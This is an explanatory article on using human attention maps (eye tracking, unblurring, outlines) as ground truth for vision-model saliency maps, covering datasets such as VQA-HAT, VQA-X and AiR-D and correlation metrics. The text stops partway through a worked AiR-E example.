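# Human attention maps as ground truth for evaluating saliency in vision models

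## Model saliency maps, human maps and how they are compared

A saliency map, sometimes called an attribution map, is a heat map that scores how much each location in an image matters to a vision model's output, such as the label "cow" or the answer to a question about the image. A human attention map records the regions of the same image that people marked, unblurred, clicked or looked at while doing a stated task. Researchers often evaluate saliency maps by comparing them with human attention maps, which they treat as the ground truth.

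A trained network does not come with a list of the pixels that decided its answer, so researchers cannot check a saliency map against a known correct one. They use human attention maps as the reference instead, because people can show where they find the evidence in each image. But this comparison assumes that the model uses the same evidence as people, and models often do not. When the two maps disagree, the cause may be the model, the method that produced the saliency map, or the human map.

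In research on eye movements, a "saliency map" is instead a prediction of where people will look. Many of the tools for scoring one map against another come from that older field.

### Three ways to compute a saliency map

The gradient method measures how sensitive a model's output is to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight gives that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, and a single backward pass computes them all. A pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its derivative or, in a color image, the largest absolute value among the color channels. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change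 the score a lot, but not necessarily that the model needs that pixel. Raw gradient maps also tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes.

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters, and class activation maps are built from the output of the last of these layers. Each filter in that layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) combines these grids into one heat map. It averages the gradient of the class score over the cells of each feature map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative totals to zero (ReLU). The result is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and αₖ is its weight. An earlier method, CAM, took the weights directly from the final layer, so it worked only for networks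 of one particular design. For the networks in the original paper, Grad-CAM maps had 14 × 14 cells, which software then stretches to the size of the image. A map this coarse can highlight a cat and leave out the dog beside it, but it can't show whether the stripes or the ears led to the prediction "tiger cat".

Masking needs no access to the inside of the network. The simplest version covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) instead covers many random parts at once. It takes a small random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random amount, multiplies the image by it so that some parts go dark, and records the score. After many such masks, a pixel's saliency is the average score over the masks that left it visible. The smooth enlargement matters because darkening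 single pixels independently can change the score sharply for reasons unrelated to the picture's content. One weakness of masking is that it may add false evidence to the image. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region revealed on a blank canvas, which a classifier may label a balloon.

### Attention weights are something else

Attention weights are numbers that a model computes during its forward pass to weight image locations. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, and each layer computes how much information each patch takes from every other patch. The weights are softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where Q and K are matrices whose rows are vectors the layer derives from the patches, and d is the number of entries in each vector. The model uses these weights to produce its output, whereas a saliency map is computed afterwards for one chosen output.

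Using a transformer's attention weights as an explanation requires choosing how to merge them into a single map. A common transformer has 12 layers with 12 sets of weights each, which makes 144 grids. Attention Rollout, a popular method, averages the sets within each layer and multiplies the layers together. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) summarizes the dispute over whether the result explains anything. Critics point out that shuffling the weights often leaves the prediction unchanged, while defenders reply that attention can be one explanation of the model's behavior without being the only one.

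Another obstacle is that raw attention weights are not class-specific. They are the same whether one asks why the model answered "malignant" or why it did not answer "benign". In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured the effect of this on a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes. They removed patches in the order of importance given by each map and recorded the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A lower score means that confidence fell faster and the map is better. Random removal scored 0.512, attention weights from the last layer 0.407, and Grad-CAM 0.336. When they averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes, which removes the class information, its score rose to 0.475, worse than that of attention. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from class information. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and the ranking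 may not carry over to stronger models.

### Kinds of human map

Eye tracking records fixations, the points where the gaze rests, and researchers blur these points to make a fixation map. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, describe the usual procedure for a benchmark of 300 photographs. Thirty-nine people looked at each photograph for two seconds, which typically gives four to six fixations per person. A Gaussian blur with a width of one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels on that screen, then spread out each fixation. One degree roughly matches both the area that the eye sees in focus and the tracker's error, but researchers can choose other widths, and a different blur can change the scores considerably.

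The viewers' task matters as much. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) took its human maps from three collections. In the first, 25 people with no knowledge of ornithology compared two similar birds and then had three seconds to classify one of them. In the second, a single radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays. In the third, 20 observers looked at faces without being given a task. The paper therefore treats gaze maps as comparable within a collection but not across collections.

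Eye trackers are expensive, so researchers can use a mouse to collect attention maps instead. In one method, people sharpen the parts of a blurred image that they need to see. The VQA-HAT dataset uses this method for visual question answering (VQA), the task of answering a written question about an image. In another method, people click on the parts of an object that they find most useful for recognizing it. Both methods record deliberate choices, while eye tracking also records places that a viewer searched and dismissed.

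The cheapest reference is an outline: a box or contour around the object or, in medicine, around the lesion. Large datasets often contain outlines already, and the pointing game, a test that counts a hit when the highest point of a saliency map falls on the named object, needs nothing more. But an outline marks where the object is. It does not rank the parts inside it, and it gives no credit to the surroundings, which people also use. (Text models have a counterpart in the rationale, the words that a person highlighted as the reason for a label.)

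### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people consider or show to be relevant, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model used. Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car on a road. If a classifier predicts "car" partly because of the road, a faithful saliency map highlights the road, and this lowers its score when it is compared with a box around the car.

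In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that tests of faithfulness should involve neither human judgments of explanations nor human labels. They reason that people who could tell whether an explanation is correct would already understand the model and would not need one. They add that human labels carry expectations about what the model *should* do, while an explanation also has to be right about the model's mistakes. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with the system's explanation. If the judge takes a convincing but false explanation for the model's actual reasoning, that may be worse than any other outcome. On this view, agreement with a human map measures only plausibility.

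Training can make saliency maps more plausible without consistently making them more faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell three kinds of brain tumor apart on 3,064 MRI slices, once normally and once with an added reward for Grad-CAM maps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The reward made the maps more plausible. Their highest point fell inside the radiologists' tumor outline in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and the share of total saliency inside the outline rose from 11% to 18%. Three masking tests of faithfulness gave mixed results. With the reward, restoring the pixels that the map ranked highest brought the prediction back faster (0.78 against 0.73, higher being better), but removing them destroyed it more slowly (0.41 against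 0.36, lower being better). A test that removes whole regions gave 0.57 for both networks. The study used one dataset and one random seed, so the small differences mean little individually. Still, the overlap with tumors alone would suggest a clear improvement in the explanations, which the masking tests do not support.

Masking tests are not a gold standard either, because their results can depend on how patches are removed. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM clearly beat a random ordering when the transformer ignored the removed patches (0.336 against 0.512). When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead, the difference almost disappeared (0.347 against 0.355), probably because black squares disrupt the model wherever they are placed.

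### Four situations behind one score

Any comparison between a saliency map and a human map involves two unknowns: whether the saliency method is faithful, and whether the model uses the regions that people marked. Each can be true or false, so there are four possible cases.

| | The model uses the human regions | The model uses other regions |
|---|---|---|
| **The saliency map is faithful** | High score, and it means what it seems to mean | Low score, and the model really does rely on other evidence |
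| **The saliency map is unfaithful** | Often a low score, although the model is not at fault | High score if the map traces objects whatever the model does; otherwise low |

A low score is consistent with three of the four cells. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the comparison, which experimenters can sometimes build in. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan pasted a small colored square into the corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where the color indicated the digit and another on images where the color was random. The first network's accuracy was 99.6% when the color still matched the digit and 46.1% when it did not, so the network plainly relied on the square. The highest point of its gradient maps fell on the square in 93.7% of the test images and on the digit in 4.8%. The accuracy test, rather than the human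 outline, places this case in the upper right cell.

The second network had only the digit to rely on, because the random colors carried no information, and it classified 98.1% of the images correctly. Yet the highest point of its gradient map fell on the digit in only 69.9% of them. In the rest it fell on the black background, never on the square. The gradient map may have been wrong in those cases, or the outline may have been too tight, since the empty middle of a zero is also evidence that it is a zero. Either way, a sound model scored about 30 points below a perfect score for reasons that had little to do with where it found its evidence.

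The cells are much harder to separate without a planted cue. In the brain tumor study, the normally trained network recognized pituitary tumors with about 95% accuracy, but the highest point of the saliency map fell on the tumor in 7% of cases. Earlier work on the same images had found that tumor type can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumor. Akter and colleagues rightly decline to say whether the map accurately shows a network taking a shortcut or poorly represents one that looks at tumors, since either may equally be true.

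A saliency map can agree well with a human map while containing almost no information about the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the saliency maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the backward pass, produced the same picture of the object however many layers were randomized. The paper also trained a network on digits with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize its examples and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance across most of the digit. Some of these maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained model. Such maps can match human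 maps because people mark objects and edge detectors outline them.

The choice of saliency method affects the score, even among methods that nobody has discredited. Ayyar and colleagues applied seven methods to one transformer and compared the results with the gaze of people who were identifying the style of Mexican buildings. The average Pearson correlation ranged from 0.39 for Grad-CAM to 0.49 for one of their own methods. The model and gaze data were the same throughout, so the differences came entirely from the saliency methods. Across large sets of ImageNet classifiers, Bang and colleagues found that saliency maps' overlap with the object box was between 0 and 0.2 using gradients and between 0.1 and 0.6 using Grad-CAM.

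The table also depends on the assumption that the human map is a good one. Bang and colleagues trained three networks in the same way to detect smiles, and all three reached 92–93% accuracy. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the mouth in 84% of images for one network, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, whose maps centered on the nose. People too can recognize a smile from the rest of the face, so an outline of the mouth alone would make the third network look faulty when a wider outline would not. Even when the locations match, the comparison doesn't show which feature the model used there. A network that labels apples by their redness uses the right region but will fail on green apples.

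Fel's thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) examines why saliency maps did little to help people understand models in complex cases. It explores two explanations. The models may not reason as people do, or the maps may reveal too little because they show where a model finds its evidence but not what it perceives there.

### Rank correlation and Pearson correlation

The two maps must be on the same grid before they can be scored, so software resizes one to match the other. Most comparisons then use two coefficients, each ranging from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement.

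Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the locations and ignores the size of the values. Each map's locations are ranked from highest to lowest, and d is the difference between a location's two ranks. With n locations and no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Pearson's correlation compares the values themselves. It subtracts each map's mean, multiplies the two maps location by location, sums the products, and divides by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares.

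Take an image with four regions:

| Region | Human value | Model value | Human rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 4 | 4 |

Only A and B have changed places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For Pearson, both means are 0.25. The products of the deviations add up to 0.045 and the sums of squares are 0.175 and 0.05, so the coefficient is 0.045/0.0935, or about 0.48. People gave region A three fifths of the total and the model gave it less than a third. Pearson's coefficient reflects that difference in size, while the rank correlation uses only the order of the regions. The pointing game would be harsher than both, because the model would miss if the named object filled region A and nothing else. With so few regions, a rank correlation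 of 0.8 is not impressive, since a random ordering does that well or better one time in six.

Evaluators must also decide how to treat negative values, which some methods give to locations that count as evidence against the class. In the tests with random weights, maps from one such method, Integrated Gradients, kept a high rank correlation with the originals when Adebayo and colleagues used absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Measures of overlap can also mislead, because two maps that both spread thinly over most of the image will overlap a great deal even if their peaks are unrelated. Stefani and colleagues report a case, with a newer type of network called Vision Mamba, in which a measure of overlap between the two distributions was close to its maximum while the Pearson correlation was close to zero.

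### The human ceiling and the center of the image

People's attention maps do not agree perfectly with one another, so a score of 1 is not a sensible target for models. The upper reference is the human ceiling, which is the score that people's maps reach against one another. A model with a correlation of 0.40 with human maps reaches 50% of the ceiling if people reach 0.80 among themselves, but 80% if they reach only 0.50. The ceiling depends on how it is computed. One person's map usually agrees better with the average of many others than with a single other map, because averaging removes individual quirks. A paper that compares people in pairs will therefore have a lower ceiling, and models will reach a higher percentage of it. A small or careless group of participants has the same effect.

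The lower end of the scale also needs a reference, and zero is too low because of center bias, the tendency of photographers to put their subject in the middle and of viewers to look at the middle of a screen. Suppose that region A in the example is the center of the picture and that B, C and D lie progressively further out. A fixed blob with the values 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the same for every image, then has a rank correlation of 1.0 with the human map and a Pearson correlation of 0.91. It scores higher than the model on both measures without using any information about the picture.

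Work on predicting gaze shows how much this matters in real data. *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2014) measures how much information various predictions carry about where people look, in bits per fixation, on 463 photographs. The upper reference, built from the fixations of all other viewers on the same image, reached 2.1 bits. A baseline built only from fixations on *other* images, which captures center bias and similar habits but nothing about the picture itself, reached 0.89 bits, or 42% of the upper reference. The best model reached 1.29 bits, which is 62% of the upper reference but only 34% of the distance from the baseline to the upper reference. Bits form a linear scale, so these percentages have an exact meaning, whereas a ratio of two correlations is only a rough guide. Both kinds of comparison need the baseline, since many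 of the published models tested did worse than it before Kümmerer and colleagues added a correction for center bias.

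## The VQA-HAT dataset of unblurred image regions

In visual question answering, the relevant part of an image depends on the question. When people see a photograph of a game, they look at the floor if asked what type of surface it shows, and at the player and the racket if asked which game it is. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, collected human attention maps for tens of thousands of questions about images and compared them with the attention weights of neural networks. Researchers still use their dataset, VQA-HAT (short for "human attention"), to evaluate much newer models.

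### Three versions of the unblurring task

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a blurred image with a question and dragged the mouse over the parts they needed to answer it. Each stroke sharpened the region slightly. The blur left the general layout of the scene visible, so workers could choose where to start.

Das and colleagues tried three versions of this task. In one, workers saw only the blurred image and the question, and had to type an answer. They sometimes brushed lightly over large areas in search of the relevant part, and they often stopped too early because they could not tell whether they had found everything. For example, a worker asked how many players were visible in a picture of three might sharpen two and answer "2" without uncovering the third. This happened with counting and yes-or-no questions.

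In another version, workers also saw the correct answer and were told to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer from the result. The remaining version added the original, sharp image. This gave workers the most information, but the task was confusing because they could already see everything and had to imagine what a person without the original would need.

To compare the versions, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened images to other people and asked them the same questions.

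| What the first worker saw | Correct answers from the sharpened image |
|---|---|
| Blurred image and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred image, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred image, question, answer and original image | 71.2% |
| *Whole image, for comparison* | 80.0% |

The dataset uses the version of the task that showed workers the answer but not the original image. People who saw the resulting partly sharpened images answered 78.7% of questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the whole image sharp. This check can detect maps that reveal too little, but not maps that reveal too much, since a fully sharpened image would also score 80.0%. Only the instructions and the pay, which rewarded speed, discouraged workers from sharpening more than necessary. There is also no score for images left entirely blurred. People can answer some questions from a blurred scene or from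 the wording alone, so it is unclear how much the sharpened parts contributed to the 78.7%.

When workers were shown the answer, they were verifying it rather than finding it, as Das and colleagues note in the published version of the paper. Their maps therefore mark the evidence for an answer they already knew.

VQA-HAT covers 58,475 of the 248,349 training question-image pairs in the VQA dataset and 1,374 of the 121,512 validation pairs. About 800 workers produced the attention maps in roughly 20,000 tasks. Researchers use the validation maps for evaluation and can use the training maps to teach models to match human attention.

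### The 2016 scores

Das and colleagues tested two networks that led the task's public ranking at the time, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN) and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt). Both compute attention weights over a grid of image features. HieCoAtt does so three times, for the question's single words, its phrases and the whole question. Training rewarded only correct answers, not attention to the regions that people use.

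Das and colleagues scaled both kinds of map to 14 × 14 cells and scored them by rank correlation. They chose this measure because changing a single setting can make a network's weights more peaked or more even without altering their order. Workers often left large areas equally blurred, which produced tied cells. To break the ties, the researchers added tiny random numbers to the human maps and averaged the results of three runs. Random tie-breaking tends to lower every score, including the agreement between people.

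| Map compared with the human maps | All validation maps | Only maps without center bias |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Task-free saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Fixed central map | 0.458 | not reported |
| Other people's maps | 0.623 | not reported |

The task-free saliency model predicts where people look when they view a picture freely for three seconds. It does not use the question, yet it reached 80% of the human ceiling of 0.623, while the best attention map reached 42%. Das and colleagues concluded that the networks did not seem to attend to the same regions as people.

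Center bias accounts for much of the task-free model's success. Its maps had a rank correlation of 0.877 with an artificial map that favors the middle of the image. That artificial map uses neither the image nor the question, but its correlation with the human maps was 0.458, so it also beat every attention map. One likely reason is that people wrote the VQA questions while looking at the pictures and tended to ask about prominent objects in the middle.

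To control for this, Das and colleagues removed every human map that had a positive correlation with the central map. This reversed the order, with HieCoAtt's whole-question map scoring 0.114 and the task-free model −0.063 on the remaining maps. The preprint calls the stable ranking of the attention models promising, while the published version says it confirms that they do not attend to the same regions as people. Both readings are defensible. The score of 0.114 is clearly above zero (standard error 0.012), so the weights contain some information about which regions are relevant to the question that center bias does not supply. But it is less than half of the original 0.264, which suggests that center bias had raised the attention maps' scores too.

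The reversal is partly a product of the selection. Every remaining human map has a zero or negative correlation with the center, so a model whose maps closely resemble the central map was bound to score badly. A less drastic correction is a partial correlation, which estimates how well two maps agree beyond what each shares with the center. Applying it to the published averages gives about 0.22 for the task-free model. This is a rough estimate because averages of correlations do not combine exactly, but it suggests that the model's maps match people's maps beyond their shared emphasis on the center. The same calculation isn't possible for the attention maps because the paper does not give their correlation with the center.

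Das and colleagues also observed that the attention maps of the more accurate network, HieCoAtt, matched people's slightly better. HieCoAtt answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for SAN. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two networks, and HieCoAtt's word map scored slightly below SAN's map.

These scores describe networks that are now of historical interest. The networks used their attention weights to combine image features, but a low weight on a cell does not show that a network did not use that part of the image, because each cell's features also carry information about the surrounding area.

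### Necessary and sufficient regions

Two maps can differ without either being wrong, because an image may contain more than one piece of evidence sufficient to answer the question. Das and colleagues discuss the related problem that if the region a person sharpened is sufficient, so is any larger region that contains it. For "What animal is present in the picture?", a map that covers the cat and half the room is as sufficient as one that covers only the cat.

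The *necessary* region, meaning the smallest one that still allows a correct answer, would be more informative. Das and colleagues argue that this is ill-defined in pixels. People would probably still recognize the cat with random pixels of it blacked out, so the smallest region would be an arbitrary scatter of dots. They suggest that the distinction needs units of meaning instead of pixels, but leave open what those units should be.

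For a classifier, we can make the definitions exact by specifying what replaces the hidden pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) calls a set of pixels sufficient if the classifier still gives the original class when everything else is hidden, and necessary if hiding the set changes the class. In both cases, no smaller part of the set may have the same effect. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary.

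These definitions also show that the argument about larger regions fails for classifiers. In one photograph, a small group of pixels was sufficient for the network ResNet50 to predict "ladybug". Adding at most 20 more pixels from it changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt, although the network classified the whole image as a ladybug. A human map may therefore contain everything a classifier needs and still not be sufficient for it.

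The sufficient sets found with Kelly and Chockler's own method averaged about 4% of the image across three networks and three datasets. Another method of ranking pixels led to sets of about 14%, so the size depends on the search as well as the network. It also depends on the confidence required. The network still classified a picture of a washbasin correctly from the sufficient pixels alone, but with a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole image. Complete sets that also matched the original confidence took up about half of the image on average.

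Many images also have several separate sufficient regions. In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a group at Oregon State University divided 5,000 ImageNet photographs into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. In about 80% of the images, a group covering no more than a fifth of the picture was enough. About 30% had more than one such group, counting groups as different if they shared at most one patch. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) reports an average of about two groups per image when no overlap was allowed and about five when groups could share one patch. The two papers' figures are consistent if a minority of images have many sufficient groups.

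When any of several image regions would be enough to answer a question, a worker who sharpens one leaves the others blurred. A network that relies on one of the others will get a low score when compared with VQA-HAT, even though its answer is sound.

### VQA-X: outlining the evidence

In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) asked people to justify an answer instead of unblurring an image to find it. They objected that earlier maps can include places people looked at while finding an answer, even if those places are not evidence for it. For example, someone asked for the name of a restaurant may look at other buildings first, and someone unblurring an image may uncover irrelevant parts.

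For the VQA-X dataset, annotators saw the whole image with the question and its answer, and outlined the objects or regions that most prominently justified the answer. Three people did this for each image, which gave 3,000 outlines for validation and 3,000 for testing. The dataset used questions that an earlier study had rated as too hard for children under nine, along with pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. This excluded questions such as "What is the color of the banana?", because it is difficult to explain how one knows a color.

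Park and colleagues compared both kinds of human map with two maps from one system. The first consists of the attention weights the system uses to choose an answer. The second comes from a separate module that takes the chosen answer and writes a sentence justifying it. This module was trained on written justifications, without any human attention maps.

| Attention map | VQA-X | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|
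| Used to choose the answer | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| Used to write the justification | 0.342 | 0.396 |

The answering weights scored almost the same on both datasets, so the change in the human task made little difference to this network. The choice of map mattered more. The justification map agrees much better with people, but the module computes it after the system has chosen its answer. It is therefore more plausible but less informative about how the system arrived at that answer. Park and colleagues used a uniform map and a random point as baselines, both of which score about zero. Even 0.396 is below the 0.458 that Das and colleagues measured for a fixed central map.

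### Vision-language models on the same maps

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text, have since replaced these networks. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, compared maps from two open VLMs with the human maps in VQA-HAT. The rank correlation was −0.201 for LLaVA-1.5 and −0.195 for LLaVA-OneVision. The overlap between model and human maps, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.010 and 0.012, respectively. These scores cannot be compared with the 0.26 from 2016, because the new maps differ too much from attention weights. The lower scores are therefore not evidence that models moved away from the regions people use as they became more capable.

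Xing and colleagues adapted a masking method called iGOS++, which the Oregon State group had developed for image classifiers. A VLM writes whole sentences, so the method must first decide which words to explain. It computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) with the original image and with a completely blurred one, and keeps the tokens whose probability depends strongly on the image. In "Yes, the painting was created by Leonardo da Vinci", the later parts of the name hardly depend on the image once the first part has been written. The model's score, f, is the sum of the log-probabilities of the kept tokens.

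The method then searches for a mask that marks each location with a value between 0 and 1. In simplified form, it minimizes

f(marked parts blurred) − f(everything else blurred) + λ₁ × (total marking) + λ₂ × (roughness),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. The first term rewards a mask whose removal makes the original answer unlikely. The second rewards a mask that is enough to bring the answer back. The third makes the mask sparse, because every marked location adds to the total, and the fourth discourages abrupt changes in the mask between neighboring pixels of similar color. A further term, which fades during the search, helps the method avoid poor solutions.

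The resulting masks do well in masking tests. On one set of questions for LLaVA-1.5, their deletion score was 0.366, compared with 0.679 for Grad-CAM (lower is better), and their insertion score was 0.811, compared with 0.441 (higher is better). Some of this advantage comes from the search optimizing almost the same quantities that the tests measure.

Rank correlation is a poor measure for sparse masks because it uses the order of all locations. Suppose a mask marks the 10 cells that the human map ranks highest in a 14 × 14 grid and leaves the other 186 tied at zero. The correlation is only about 0.38 if tied cells share an average rank, and about 0.15 on average if ties are broken at random. With random tie-breaking, which Das and colleagues used, even a perfectly placed mask would score below the 2016 attention weights. Overlap scores are also limited for sparse masks. If people mark a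 fifth of the image and the mask marks a hundredth, the overlap cannot exceed 0.05, even when the mask lies entirely inside the human region.

Sparsity alone pulls the correlation toward zero but not below it, so the negative scores must have another cause. The masks may have fallen outside the human regions, or the search may have left faint values in the unmarked area whose order happens to correlate negatively with the human maps. Optimized masks can also be adversarial, disrupting the model with a few well-chosen pixels without covering the features it normally uses. According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, this was a serious problem for the predecessor of iGOS++, especially in detailed masks, and the reward for bringing the answer back was added to counter it. Xing and colleagues report no central map or human ceiling with their VQA-HAT scores, which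 makes the cause harder to find.

A later experiment shows how much the result depends on the saliency method. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, applied six methods to one VLM, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and compared the resulting maps with VQA-HAT maps averaged over at least three people. Raw attention weights, Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM all gave correlations between −0.01 and 0.02. A method that combines attention weights with gradients gave −0.153 with all the model's layers and 0.171 with only the last 12. Shen's own method, which gives later layers more weight, reached 0.250. A negative correlation is therefore not enough to show that a VLM relies on regions other than those people unblurred. The 0.250 may be somewhat inflated, because Shen reports the settings that gave the best results.

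Shen also ran the masking tests on the human maps as if they were saliency maps, starting insertion from a blurred image.

| Map used to rank the image parts | Deletion, top 30% (lower is better) | Insertion, top 30% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Shen's method | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human maps | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The human maps did better than all six methods. Removing the regions that people had sharpened lowered the model's confidence in its answer fastest, and restoring them raised it fastest. This is evidence that the VLM did use those regions, and that the near-zero scores of the standard methods reflect faults in the methods more than in the model. A central map might also have done well in these tests, but Shen did not include one.

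The model and the workers can still differ on individual images for good reasons. When the question was what type of tennis court a picture showed, workers sharpened the player, while Shen's map for the model highlighted the clay surface and the lines. When the question was whether people in a boat were going forward or backward, workers sharpened the boat, while the model's map highlighted the oars and the splash. The model answered both questions correctly, and its map arguably shows the better evidence in both cases.

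### Correct answers and plausible regions

Xing and colleagues also examined whether a VLM that focuses on the right part of an image gives the right answer. They took 100 questions at random and sorted each model's responses by whether the answer was correct and whether the region in the optimized mask agreed with human intuition. Besides the two LLaVA models, they tested Cambrian, a VLM that combines several image encoders.

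On questions about the whole scene, all three models tended to give correct answers with plausible regions. On questions about spatial relations or requiring reasoning, they often answered incorrectly even when the mask covered the right region. LLaVA-OneVision had more plausible regions than the other two on most question types, but was not consistently more accurate. Cambrian did well at counting, although its masks often covered regions that made little sense to people. Errors could sometimes be traced to the region. When asked for the color of a flower, LLaVA-OneVision answered "yellow", and its mask covered the pistil instead of the petals.

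The comparison is small, with 100 questions across five types, and it relies on subjective judgments. It is also affected by the uncertainty about the masks. A correct answer with an implausible region could mean that the model guessed from patterns in its training data, that it used evidence people overlooked, or that the mask was wrong. Wrong answers with plausible regions are easier to interpret, since finding the right part of a picture is not enough to work out how two objects in it are related.

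Xing and colleagues themselves think human attention is "not very relevant for analyzing models", because deep networks often reach decisions by different mechanisms from people. In their view, which image regions a model attends to is a fact about the model and does not need to match anything. That is a good reason not to rank saliency methods by their agreement with VQA-HAT. Human judgments of relevance can still be useful, and the 100-question comparison depends on them.

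In one practical example, the Oregon State group applied iGOS++ to a network trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The heat maps sometimes highlighted printed characters at the edge of the image. The researchers knew that printed characters are not symptoms, so they tested whether the network was relying on them. When they blurred the chest and left only the character visible, the network still classified some patients as having COVID-19, which confirmed the fault.

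## Eye tracking during visual question answering

The workers who made the VQA-HAT maps already knew the answer when they chose what to sharpen. An eye tracker can record where people look while they are still searching for the answer. *AiR* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced AiR-D, the first dataset of gaze recorded during VQA, which also includes whether each person went on to answer correctly. *Attention in Reasoning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) added further analyses of the same recordings.

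### The AiR-D recordings

The questions come from GQA, a dataset of questions that a program generated from templates and scene graphs, which list the objects in an image with their attributes and relationships. Such questions can be trivial or ambiguous, so Chen and colleagues kept only images with at least 16 listed relationships and only questions whose relevant objects covered no more than 4% of the image. One of the researchers then picked 1,422 questions about 987 images by hand. Few of these questions can be answered at a glance, and the researcher made sure that each had a single correct answer.

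Twenty paid participants, 16 men and 4 women, wore a headset with a built-in eye tracker. They read each question for as long as they liked, saw the image for three seconds, and then answered. Mean accuracy was 77.64%. Everyone was right on 479 questions, participants split on 934, and nobody was right on the remaining nine. The researchers pooled everyone's fixations into one map per question, and made separate maps for correct and incorrect answerers.

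People who answered incorrectly made about as many fixations per image as those who answered correctly (10.27 versus 10.12 on average). The two groups' average maps over all images were also almost identical (Pearson correlation 0.997), so center bias does not explain the errors. Any difference between the groups must therefore lie in what they looked at within each image.

### The AiR-E score

AiR-E measures how well an attention map covers the objects needed at each step of answering a question. It scores model and human attention maps against the same object boxes from GQA's annotations, rather than comparing them with each other directly.

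GQA supplies a small program for each question. Chen and colleagues reduced the 127 types of instruction in these programs to eight operations. "Select" finds all objects of a category, "filter" narrows them by an attribute, and "relate" connects two groups of objects. "Query" reads an attribute, such as a color, while "verify" checks whether an object has a given attribute. "Compare" compares the attributes of several objects, and "and" and "or" combine earlier results.

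Each operation has its own image regions. "Select" uses the boxes around every object of the category. "Filter", "query" and "verify" use the boxes from the previous step, and "relate" combines the previous step's boxes with those of a new category.

Scoring a map A starts with standardizing it to A*(x) = (A(x) − μ)/σ at each pixel x, where μ and σ are the map's mean and standard deviation. The score of a box is the average of A* inside it. A score of 0 means that the box's average attention equals that of the whole image, and 2 means that it is two standard deviations higher. If a step needs only one set of boxes, or any one of several sets, its score is that of the highest-scoring box. If it needs several sets together, its score is the average of the sets' scores.

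For the question "Is there a bag to the left of the girl that is wearing jeans?", suppose a map has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and its average value is 0.40 in the box around the jeans, 0.55 around the girl and 0.25 around the bag. The scores for the boxes are then 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0.

| Step | Operation | Boxes that count | AiR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select the jeans | Jeans | 2.0 |
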